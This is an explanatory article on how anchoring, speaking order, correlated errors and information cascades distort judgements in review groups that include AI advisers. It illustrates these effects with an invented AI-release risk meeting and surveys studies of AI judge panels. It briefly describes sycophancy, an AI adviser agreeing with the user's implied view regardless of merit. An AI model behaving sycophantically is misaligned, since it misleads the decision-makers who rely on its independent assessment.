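# Order effects and anchoring when eliciting assessments from AI advisers and staff

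## Why a review group needs independent judgements

Order effects and anchoring are two ways that the method of asking for a judgement changes the answer. An order effect is a change caused only by the sequence in which views, evidence or options appear. Anchoring is the pull of an earlier number or opinion on a later estimate. Both arise in review groups, in which people, AI systems or both assess the same question for a decision. Psychologists have studied these effects in people since the middle of the twentieth century. Research involving AI is newer. AI models lean towards the views they are shown, and people lean towards the answers AI models give. Elicitation, the procedure for asking for and recording judgements, is the part of this process that an organisation can most easily change.

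Suppose five people at an AI company must estimate the chance that a new system is unsafe to release. They also consult an AI adviser, an AI model whose assessment they will use in the decision. The head of the group speaks first and says 5%. An engineer says 8%. The other three people say 5%, 7% and 6%, and the AI adviser, whose prompt contains the discussion so far, answers 6%. The minutes record that six assessors put the risk between 5% and 8%.

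The case is invented, but real decisions also rest on small groups of staff. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic based one risk determination in its February 2026 report mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

### Private judgement and public statement

Suppose the engineer walked into the room thinking 20% but said 8%. The 20% is her private judgement, the answer she would have given before learning anyone else's view, and the 8% is her public statement. In a limited sense, an AI adviser also has a private judgement, which is the answer it would give to the same question with nobody's estimate in the prompt. This definition doesn't depend on any theory of the model's inner life.

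She may have said 8% instead of 20% for any of three reasons. She may have learned something, such as a reassuring test result that the head mentioned and she had not seen, in which case 8% is her honest and better-informed view. She may have started from the head's 5% without noticing, gone over the evidence from there, and stopped too early, in which case she sincerely believes 8% but has no new reason to. Or she may still think 20% and have said 8% to fit in or to please the head.

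*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) gave two of these influences the names still used today. Informational influence is accepting what another person supplies "as evidence about reality". Normative influence is conforming to what another person hopes for or expects. Deutsch and Gerard added that the two usually occur together, and that people can say things they don't believe. The unnoticed pull fits neither name well, because the engineer treats the head's number as evidence without deciding that it is. In an AI adviser, the closest equivalent of wanting to please is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user's stated or implied view regardless of its merits.

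The minutes show 5%, then 8%, in every version of the story. A decision-maker should use the 8% if the engineer learned about a test, but the unrecorded 20% if she was anchored or polite.

Asking a reviewer afterwards whether the group influenced her helps less than one would hope. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) interviewed students who had gone along with a unanimous but plainly wrong group. Some had concluded that the group was right and they were wrong, while others had not wanted to spoil the experimenter's results. All the students who yielded underestimated how often they had done so.

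Experimenters can learn more by running the same situation several ways. Deutsch and Gerard had students match the lengths of lines after seeing wrong answers that appeared to come from other participants but came from confederates or faked signals. Face to face, the students made an average of 7.1 errors in the direction of the wrong answers. Other students, who pressed buttons behind partitions so that nobody could watch them, still averaged 5.9. Deutsch and Gerard attributed much of this remaining influence to people treating the judgements of others as a fairly trustworthy source of information. When they kept the partitions but offered theatre tickets to the groups that made the fewest errors, the average rose to 12.5. The prize rewarded accuracy, and the signals carried no more information than before, but the students now belonged to a group, and about half of them mentioned feeling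 an obligation to the other members.

Each condition had only 13 to 15 students, and some of those in the partitioned rooms had not understood that their answers were anonymous. The logic of the comparison still holds, but a meeting allows no such comparison because it happens once and cannot be rerun with the head keeping quiet.

### The effective number of judges

A review group asks six assessors instead of one so that their errors partly cancel. How much the errors cancel depends on the assessors' independence, the degree to which their errors are unrelated.

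Write each estimate as the truth plus an error. Assume that over many such questions each judge's errors average zero and have variance s², and that the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The error of the group's average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. Here that means n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives:

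Variance of the average = (1/n²) × [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] = (s²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0 this is s²/n, the familiar result for independent errors. With r = 1 it is s², and the whole group is worth one person. In between, one can ask how many fully independent judges would give an average as accurate as the group's. Call that number m, set s²/m equal to the expression above, and solve:

Effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

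As n grows, this approaches 1/r and never passes it.

| Correlation between errors | 5 judges count as | 20 judges count as | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |

At r = 0.3, expanding a group from five people to twenty adds the equivalent of about 0.7 independent judges. Keeping the same five people and reducing the correlation to 0.1 adds about 1.3. This is the main reason to care about elicitation, since changing a procedure is usually cheaper than finding fifteen more experts.

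*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), which applies the formula to AI judges, traces it to the "design effect" that Leslie Kish set out in a 1965 textbook on survey sampling. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out the general idea that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller set of independent ones, and warned that the value of each further source can drop very fast. At r = 0.3, three judges count as 1.9 independent judges and twenty count as 3.0, so the seventeen extra judges add the equivalent of only 1.1. *RoPoLL* (2026), a paper on panels of AI judges, therefore goes too far in saying that judges added beyond about 1/r, or about three in this case, add "essentially nothing".

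The ceiling exists because averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares. For positive r, we can split each judge's error into a common part with variance rs² and a personal part with variance (1 − r)s². The variance of the average is then rs² + (1 − r)s²/n. Adding judges shrinks only the second term. If all six assessors in the release meeting read the same evaluation report, and the report missed a failure, the resulting error belongs to the common part, so a seventh reader would not help.

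A constant bias is worse still, because r does not capture it. Correlation measures only how errors vary together around their mean. If everyone at the company is ten percentage points too optimistic about every system, the effective number of judges could still be high.

### How large the correlation is in practice

Estimating r requires many questions with known answers, which release decisions rarely provide. The best measurements come from panels of AI judges, because AI models will answer thousands of test questions.

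In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. The models' errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could raise that to at most 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. In a simulation where the models kept their individual error patterns but voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. The nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent judges on the pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, so reasonable but differing readings of ambiguous pairs don't seem to explain most of the shared error.

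Other panels show similar overlap. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations checked labels for online shopping products. Their errors correlated at 0.36, so they counted as about 2.6 independent judges. The problem persists with newer and more accurate models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two responses. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21 and counted as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three much stronger models from different companies, had a correlation of 0.56 and counted as 1.4.

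For comparison, Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset. The estimate draws labels from a pooled total and treats the annotators as interchangeable, so it is a loose guide at best. Labelling sentences is also very different from judging whether to release an AI system.

None of the models in Kohli's panel saw another model's answer, so their correlation came from what they had in common before the test began. Colleagues who share a profession, an employer and a set of documents will also have correlated judgements to some extent. No elicitation procedure can remove that existing correlation, but it can stop the meeting from adding more. If six assessors arrive with a correlation of 0.3, they count as 2.4 independent judges. If hearing the head first raises the correlation to 0.7, they count as 1.3.

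### Why influenced agreement looks like confirmation

Six estimates between 5% and 8% would be strong evidence if six people had produced them separately. When people influence each other's answers, the spread narrows, but the average doesn't necessarily get closer to the truth. Someone reading the minutes sees only the narrow spread and can't tell whether influence produced it.

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) shows that, for yes-or-no questions, the verdicts alone cannot distinguish a panel that is unanimously wrong from one that is unanimously right. Unanimity is reassuring because we assume the advisers' judgements are independent. By the paper's formula, five independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time will be right almost 99% of the time when they are unanimous. Correlated errors make unanimous mistakes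 much more common. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected under independence.

The same model also implies that a good independent group should disagree in public quite often. With twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. Sasahara and colleagues define a "dissent deficit" as less dissent than this baseline predicts, after allowing for easy questions and unequal ability. A company that keeps its review records could check them for a deficit. Finding one would be evidence that the members' errors are correlated, but it would not show whether influence or common background is responsible.

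Readers of the minutes mostly don't correct for this, though in principle they could. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found in experiments that many people ignore double-counting when their sources overlap, so they change their beliefs too much in response to repeated stories. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) retells Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. The mistake compounds when people speak in turn. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a review of research on how people learn from watching one another, describes a model in which each observer assumes that everyone before them decided alone. In this model, the earliest views get far too much weight, and later observers become very confident in mistaken beliefs.

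If an AI adviser has read the same test reports as the engineers, its agreement with them partly reflects evidence they already have. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats an AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know. When the person and the AI have little information in common, the advice still helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable one is worth consulting. With high overlap, either the person alone or the AI alone does better than the person with advice. These results are theoretical, not experimental, but they show how accurate advice can do harm.

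### What independence is for

A review group can sometimes benefit from letting its members hear each other. The variance of the group's average is s², the error variance of each individual, divided by the effective number of judges, so the group can improve by lowering s² or by raising the effective number. Sharing information often makes each person more accurate, which lowers s², while also making their errors more alike, which reduces the effective number of judges.

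If five judges' errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and a correlation of 0.3, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 6.6 points. If a joint briefing on the test results then cuts the individual figure to 7 points and raises the correlation to 0.5, the group falls from 2.3 effective judges to 1.7, but the standard deviation for its average also falls, to 5.4 points, so the briefing is worthwhile. If the briefing had raised the correlation without making anybody more accurate, the group's average would have become less accurate. This is roughly what happens when the head announces a number without giving reasons.

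Hossain and colleagues found that a mixed panel could be less or more accurate than a panel of only strong models. On a general test of response quality, the majority vote of the three strong models was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, although it was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges and the three strong models to only 1.4. On a safety dataset, where the strong models had a much smaller advantage in accuracy, the mixed panel was right more often (71.3% against 68.0%).

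Independence is also hard to recover once a group gives it up. A group that has written down its private judgements can still hear about the reassuring test an hour later and revise. But once the engineer has heard the head say 5%, nobody can find out for certain what she would have said had she not heard it.

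## How a first number or opinion pulls one person's judgement

The engineer in the release meeting had some reason to move towards the head's 5%, since the head might know something. People also move towards numbers that carry no information. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known demonstration. Participants watched the spin of a wheel of fortune that was rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not shrink the gap.

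Psychologists often summarise such results with the anchoring index, which Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced in 1995. It is the difference between the estimates that follow a high and a low anchor, divided by the difference between the anchors:

Anchoring index = (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55 ≈ 0.36

An anchoring index of 0 means the anchor has no effect, and an index of 1 means estimates move point for point with it. The ideal index is 0 for a number from a random wheel, but usually higher for a colleague's estimate. If the head and the engineer hold separate evidence of equal quality, the engineer should move halfway towards the head's number, which gives an index of 0.5. The index therefore measures how far a number moves people, and that movement is entirely error only when the number is uninformative.

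An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished thinking. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 when the numbers were listed in ascending order and 2,250 when they were listed in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. People make the same mistake when they estimate risk, starting from the chance that one part fails and adjusting too little for the number of parts. If a system has twenty independent safeguards and each has a 2% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 33%. Keeping the head of the group quiet does not prevent this kind of anchoring.

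### Why people stay near the anchor

Tversky and Kahneman thought this happens because people start at the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. For example, someone who thinks any figure between 25% and 45% is plausible would stop at 45% if she started from 65%, and at 25% if she started from 10%, because those are the first plausible figures she would reach.

According to the selective accessibility account, the error comes from what people recall. To decide whether the figure is above or below 65%, a person considers whether it could be 65%, and facts that fit a high figure come to mind, such as that Africa has many countries. Those facts are still in mind when she makes her own estimate. On this account, hearing the head say 5% makes the engineer think of the tests the system passed. She may think hard and still go wrong, because the facts she recalls are a lopsided sample of what she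 knows.

*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder and colleagues, 2017) argues that it can be sensible to stop adjusting early. Each further adjustment takes time and improves the estimate by less than the one before, so eventually the gain is no longer worth the time. Starting from the number is often sensible too, because in ordinary conversation people mention numbers for a reason.

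These accounts lead to different expectations about what should help:

| | Adjustment stops too soon | Selective recall | Economy of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Helps, because the plausible range is narrower | Unclear, because experts can recall more on both sides | Helps, because good adjustments cost less |
| Incentives | Help, by prolonging adjustment | Do little | Help if errors become costlier than time |
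| Warnings | Help if people then adjust further | Do little | Help only if more effort seems worthwhile |
| Considering the opposite | Helps somewhat | Helps most, by balancing the evidence | Helps if it is worth the time |

In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) tested the economy-of-effort account by penalising people for time and for mistakes. Participants predicted when a traveller's bus would leave, using a timetable and ten past departures. When there was no time penalty, their predictions covered 50.7% of the distance from their apparent starting point to the right answer. When they lost points for each second, this fell to 31.0%. Penalising errors raised it from 31.6% to 50.1%. The analysis included only 24 people, and the researchers had to infer the starting points from the pattern of errors, but a second experiment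 in which they supplied the starting points gave the same result.

A larger set of studies provides evidence against adjustment. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if people adjust step by step, giving them less time should leave them closer to the anchor. They found no such effect in four studies with 898 participants. Lieder's participants could choose how long to think, which may explain part of the difference. There is also evidence against selective recall, as Harris and colleagues reported in 2019 that they had failed to replicate one of its key results. The results of *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, fit adjustment better than selective recall. They also fit accounts that attribute anchoring to noise in people's judgements, and no single mechanism explains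 the results of all these studies.

An anchor may also change how people use numbers without changing their beliefs, an effect psychologists call scale distortion. An engineer who hears 5% might then call a worrying risk "8%" while being as worried about it as before. The evidence for this is mixed, but asking reviewers what they would do, as well as for a number, is an easy precaution.

### What helps an individual resist

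Research leaves little doubt that anchoring is real. In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten combined 2,601 measured effects and found an average of 0.83 standard deviations, which remained large after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But the effects varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to the size of the effect in any particular meeting.

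Expertise gives some protection against anchoring. In the 1,968-person experiment, people who felt they knew more about the subject anchored less. But legal professionals showed little advantage over laypeople in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 29 studies of damages awards and prison terms. In studies that compared a high anchor with a low one, the effect was 0.84 standard deviations among professionals and 0.94 among laypeople, a difference that could easily be chance. The professional group included law students, which may have hidden some of the benefit of experience. Even so, a company shouldn't assume that its senior engineers are immune, and it can't easily identify the people who are. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, by Röseler, Weber and colleagues, bases the conclusion in its title on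 more than 50,000 anchored estimates.

The evidence that incentives reduce anchoring has weakened with better methods. Schley and Weingarten found smaller anchoring effects in studies that used incentives, but those studies may have differed from the rest in other ways. When the preregistered experiment varied incentives directly, they made little or no difference. Lieder and colleagues' review of earlier work suggests that motivation helps only when people know which way to adjust, which may explain this result. For example, an engineer who can't tell whether 5% is too high or too low wouldn't know how to use the extra effort.

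Warning people about an anchor does no better. In a 1996 experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people guessed how many physicians the local phone book listed after seeing an anchor. Some were told that the anchor would contaminate their answers and that they should correct for it, but they still guessed higher than people who saw no anchor. More recently, in *Replicating Epley and Gilovich*, Röseler, Bögler and colleagues repeated three influential experiments with 657 participants and found that forewarning did not change the size of the effect. Mental load made no difference in these replications either, although it increased anchoring in the 1,968-person experiment.

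Considering the opposite has the best reputation among techniques that a person can use alone. Before giving a number, the engineer would write down reasons why 5% might be too low: which failures the tests could have missed, or which past systems looked equally safe. This gives her something specific to do, which a warning does not. Schley and Weingarten found smaller effects in studies with debiasing measures, and the preregistered experiment confirmed that such measures reduce anchoring. These measures don't reliably remove it, so hiding the number until she has answered is still safer.

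### Random numbers and informative ones

Absurd anchors, like the one that made the wheel experiment famous, have weaker effects than other anchors. Schley and Weingarten found reduced or null effects for random numbers, for numbers on a different scale from the answer, and for numbers that people happened to see. In the five experiments of *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?*, a number had an effect only when related meaning came with it. Research on what people will pay for goods also produced strong early results followed by weaker and less consistent ones, according to *Anchoring in Economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020).

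An anchor has a larger effect when it is more informative about the right answer, as the preregistered experiment found. The legal studies found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. Irrelevant anchors, such as an award in an unrelated case, had an effect of 0.72 standard deviations, compared with 1.08 for anchors that came from a party to the dispute. But irrelevant anchors still clearly affected people's judgements. In some of the studies that Bystranowski and colleagues review, participants followed a prosecutor's sentencing demand even though they knew that it was random.

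A number spoken in a review meeting has nearly all the features that strengthen an anchor. It answers the same question on the same scale, and it comes from someone who probably knows the subject. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* cites work in which people gave more weight to anchors from knowledgeable sources. The laboratory average may therefore understate how far the head's 5% moves the engineer. But part of that movement is a reasonable response to a colleague's opinion and shouldn't be counted as bias.

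### The order of evidence

A reviewer who never hears a colleague's opinion still has to read the evidence in some order. The most influential account of what follows is the belief-adjustment model, which Hogarth and Einhorn published in its full form in 1992. It treats the current belief as an anchor and each new finding as a reason to adjust:

S_k = S_{k−1} + w_k [s(x_k) − R]

Here S_k is the strength of belief after the k-th finding, on a scale from 0 to 1, and S_{k−1} is the strength of belief just before it. The term s(x_k) is how strongly the person thinks the finding counts, R is the reference point for judging it, and w_k is the weight it gets. When people judge whether a finding supports or undermines a claim, R is 0 and s(x_k) runs from −1 to +1.

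The weight, w_k, depends on the current belief, S_{k−1}. It is αS_{k−1} for a finding against the claim and β(1 − S_{k−1}) for a finding in its favour. The constants α and β, between 0 and 1, describe how sensitive the person is to each kind of finding. The more strongly someone believes a claim, the more a finding against it lowers the belief and the less a finding in its favour raises it. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes this as a contrast or surprise effect.

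Suppose a reviewer's belief that a system is safe starts at 0.5, with α and β both equal to 1. She will read one reassuring test result of strength +0.4 and one worrying result of strength −0.4.

| Order | After first result | After second result |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring, then worrying | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70 | 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.42 |
| Worrying, then reassuring | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.58 |

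The same two results leave her at 0.42 or 0.58, depending on which comes last. This is a recency effect, in which the latest item has the most influence. By the rules of probability, two independent results of equal and opposite strength cancel, so she should end at 0.5 in either order.

If the favourable result has strength p and the unfavourable one strength n, the two orders produce final beliefs that differ by n × p, whatever the reviewer believed at the start. Here the difference is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Stronger conflicting results therefore produce larger order effects. When both results are favourable, each removes a fixed fraction of the remaining doubt, so their order makes no difference. The same holds for two unfavourable results.

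These predictions assume that people update after each item. Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency whenever people with mixed evidence report a belief at every step. They also expected it when people give only a final judgement on complex material, because people still work through such material piece by piece. They expected primacy, in which the earliest item has the most influence, when people give one judgement at the end of a short, simple series. The first item then becomes the anchor, and people make a single adjustment for everything that follows. Long series should also push towards primacy, as people become less responsive to new evidence.

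Experiments support the recency prediction fairly well. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency with conflicting evidence, and stronger recency when the items differed more in value. Training meant to help participants understand the task did not remove it. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), order still affected participants' beliefs despite practice with feedback. They classified aircraft as hostile or commercial from two clues, the route and an identification signal, and learned the correct answer after each trial.

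In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts gave tax professionals information about ambiguous tax treatments. The order of the information affected experienced professionals but the client's preference did not, while the reverse was true of inexperienced professionals. A senior reviewer may therefore resist pressure from a product team and still give too much weight to the last page of a test report.

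If all six assessors read that report from front to back, the order will tend to bias them in the same direction. If half of them read the sections in reverse, some of that bias would cancel out. Asking for one judgement after all the reading, instead of a running estimate, removes one cause of recency bias, though people may still update as they go when the material is long and technical.

### Revising an assessment already given

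People might anchor on their own first estimates. If so, asking reviewers to write down private judgements would have a serious drawback, because they might cling to those judgements when better evidence arrived. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, tested this in a randomised trial with 108 computer science researchers, most of them PhD students.

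Each participant reviewed the same invented paper during a video call. The control group saw the main result as an animated chart, in which the method improved a score from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other group saw a chart frozen on its first frame, where the score rose only to 2.23. After these reviewers submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a fault in the website, asked them to reload the page and invited them to revise. Reviewers who thought the authors had caused the fault might have marked the paper down for carelessness. If the reviewers did not anchor, their revised scores should match those of the control group.

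| Average score | Frozen chart, first review | Same reviewers, revised | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised scores did not differ significantly from the control scores. A randomly chosen control reviewer had a 50% chance of giving a higher overall score than a randomly chosen reviser, counting ties as half, as expected without anchoring.

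The overall score is weak evidence, however. The 95% confidence interval around that 50% ran from 40% to 61%, and the gap that the frozen chart initially created was only 59%. The trial therefore can't rule out that reviewers barely corrected their overall scores, and 39 of the 54 left them unchanged. The evaluation score, which covers how well a paper's evidence supports its conclusions, is stronger evidence. The frozen chart produced a gap of 64% there, and the interval after revision ran from 38% to 59%, so most reviewers probably anchored little or not at all on this narrower question.

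The conditions also favoured revision, because the new information was clear, the mistake was nobody's fault, and no colleague had seen the first score. Liu and colleagues note that reviewers may defend a position more stubbornly when others are watching, although a separate trial of conference discussions found no herding. The 13 least confident revisers averaged 5.62, against 6.15 for equally unconfident controls, but with groups that small the difference is only a reason for further research.

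The trial makes it reasonable for a review group to record private judgements early and ask for revisions later. The engineer who writes down 20% and then learns of a reassuring test can probably take it into account, especially if the person asking tells her exactly what has changed and asks a specific question about it. Her revision should also be private, because the trial doesn't show that people can adjust this well when they must change their minds in front of the head.

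## What happens when people of equal rank speak in turn

Suppose the release meeting had no head, and nine engineers of equal rank took turns saying only "safe" or "unsafe". Even if none of them anchored or wanted to please anyone, and all of them reasoned perfectly, they could do much worse than by voting separately. Their statements can turn into an information cascade, a run of identical statements in which later speakers rationally set aside their own evidence. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out the theory independently.

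### How a cascade forms

Before the meeting, the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each engineer has studied different evidence, which has a two-in-three chance of pointing to the right answer. Each hears the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them, and anyone whose information is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

Ann speaks first. She has only her own evidence, so she says what it suggests, and everyone can infer what she saw.

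Bob speaks next. If his evidence supports Ann's verdict, he repeats her verdict. If it points to the opposite verdict, his evidence and hers cancel out and he tosses a coin.

If Ann and Bob disagreed, their evidence must have pointed in opposite directions, so it cancels out and Carol has only her own evidence to go on, as Ann did. If both said "safe", Ann's evidence certainly pointed to "safe" and Bob's probably did, although he may have tossed a coin. Even if Carol's own evidence points to "unsafe", the system is still 56% likely to be safe, so she says "safe".

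Dan knows that Carol would have said "safe" whatever she had seen, so he learns nothing from her statement. He is in the same position she was in, and he says "safe" too, as does everyone after him. Seven engineers may have evidence that the system is unsafe, and nobody will hear about it.

To find how often this goes wrong, suppose the system is unsafe. Ann is right with probability 2/3. If she is, Bob agrees with her when his evidence is also right (2/3), or when it is wrong and the coin toss favors her answer (1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6).

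Both right: 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/6) = 5/9

Both wrong: 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9

They disagree: 1 − 5/9 − 2/9 = 2/9

If they disagree, the process starts again with Carol and Dan. A long sequence therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 2/(5 + 2) = 2/7, or about 29%, which matches Bikhchandani and colleagues' general formula. An engineer working alone would be wrong 33% of the time, so hearing all those colleagues barely helps. The majority of just three engineers who voted separately would be wrong 26% of the time.

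| Nine engineers, each right two times in three | Speaking in turn | Voting separately |
|---|---|---|
| The majority is wrong | 29% | 14% |
| All nine agree | 78% | 3% |
| The group is wrong when all nine agree | 29% | 0.2% |

Unanimity is common when people speak in turn because two people are enough to produce it. It is no reason to be more confident in the answer, since a unanimous group is wrong just as often as any other group that has settled on an answer.

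Banerjee gives a more extreme case. A hundred people choose between restaurants A and B, and general opinion favours A by 51% to 49%. Ninety-nine of them have private information that B is better, but the one whose information favours A happens to choose first. The second person's information cancels out the first person's, so she goes by general opinion and picks A. The others learn nothing from her choice, so the third person faces the same decision, and all hundred end up at A. If the second person had followed her own information, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after.

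### What prevents or breaks a cascade

Carol was only 56% confident when she said "safe", and the fiftieth speaker in the same cascade would be no more confident, so cascades break easily. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that one new piece of public evidence, even if slightly weaker than each person's private evidence, can be enough to make the next speaker consult her own evidence again. They contrast this with conformity enforced by punishing dissent, which gets harder to shift as more people join. If a unanimous review group changes its mind as soon as somebody mentions one more test result, its members may have been in a cascade.

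Small changes in how people speak also help. If people who are torn always state their own view instead of tossing a coin, the chance of settling on the wrong answer falls from 29% to 20%. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* similarly points out that a second speaker who slightly overrates her own evidence improves the decisions of everyone after her, though not her own. Stating the evidence along with the verdict helps far more. The ninth engineer would then know what all nine had seen, and her verdict would be as good as the majority of nine separate votes.

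Cascades also depend on coarse answers. If the engineers give the probability that the system is safe, Ann says 67% or 33%. Bob can then answer 80%, 50% or 20%, and the others can always tell from his number which way his evidence pointed. In principle, the ninth speaker can work out everything the other eight saw. But adding only one more option may make things worse. In one of the survey's examples, evidence is right 70% of the time and people choose between 0, ½ and 1, with large errors penalised disproportionately more than small ones. Because 0.7 is closer to ½ than to 1, and 0.3 is closer to ½ than to 0, the first speaker chooses ½ whatever she has seen. A form that offers "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe" could have the same effect.

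Both 1992 papers also suggest keeping the earliest choices hidden for a while. Banerjee notes that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. This is the logic behind Delphi and similar methods, which collect judgements before people hear each other.

### Whether real people form cascades

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested the theory with two urns. Participants each learned the result of a private draw, then announced in turn which urn they thought the draws came from. They earned money for a correct answer. When the first announcements agreed, later participants usually followed them, as the theory predicts.

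Later experiments cast doubt on the reasoning behind this behaviour. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found little sign that people updated rationally. The simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better. Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, ran an expanded version with 227 people and concluded that fewer than 10% could make the necessary deductions.

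So the 29% figure applies to perfect reasoners and is not a forecast for a meeting. People who rely on their own evidence more than a perfect reasoner would help the group. But outside the laboratory, people have sometimes followed others too far. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* cites research on kidney transplants in which patients turned down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused those kidneys.

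### Giving in to a group that is plainly wrong

In a cascade, people follow others because the others' evidence is worth more than their own, but Asch's experiments showed that people also follow when the others' evidence is worth almost nothing. Each group had seven to nine students, and all but one were working for Asch. Everyone said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth, with the real participant answering last or nearly last. In some rounds, all the others gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with them 36.8% of the time, although people judging the lines alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of the participants never went along. When one other person in the group answered correctly, errors fell to about a quarter of their usual level.

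In another version, the others still answered aloud but the real participant wrote his answers privately. He gave in much less often, which suggests that much of the original effect came from having to disagree in public. But privacy does not remove all the influence, as Deutsch and Gerard found when they put people behind partitions. A secret ballot at the end of a spoken round would therefore spare people the embarrassment of open dissent, but it would come too late to recover what they thought at the start.

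In Asch's experiments, the right answer was obvious and everyone who spoke before the participant disagreed with him. Review meetings usually differ in both respects. Harder questions should make people more willing to learn from each other, but Asch found that a single dissenter makes it much easier for others to resist the majority.

### Why the first number counts for more

The engineers in the original release meeting gave percentages, so their narrow range of answers was not strictly a cascade. In *Anchoring in Deliberations*, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2018) offer a model that fits such a meeting better. They call its result anchoring, but it is more precisely a first-speaker effect, meaning the extra influence a member has on the outcome only because they spoke first.

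In the simplest version, the members of a group regard each other as equally reliable and want only to find the right number. One member announces an estimate, and the others move their own estimates halfway towards it. The next member then announces her updated estimate, and the others again move halfway towards it. They continue around the table, for several rounds if necessary, until they agree.

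Although the rule is the same for every speaker, those who speak earlier have more influence on the outcome. Half of the second member's statement comes from the first member. In the third member's statement, the first member's estimate has a weight of one half and the second's has a weight of one quarter. In the final consensus, each member's original estimate has half the weight of the one before it. For a group of five, the weights are about 52%, 26%, 13%, 6% and 3%.

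Suppose four of the five privately think the risk is 20% and one thinks it is 5%, so their average is 17%. If the one who thinks 5% speaks first, the group agrees on 12.3%, and if she speaks last, it agrees on 19.5%. Speaking in turn also makes the group's estimate less accurate. If the members' original errors are independent and equally large, the effective number of judges is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, which is 2.8 for a group of five and never rises above 3, however many people join.

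Hartmann and Rafiee Rad also simulated groups whose members differed in reliability. The first speaker had an advantage even when she was less reliable than everyone else. The advantage shrank when members could judge more precisely how much less reliable she was.

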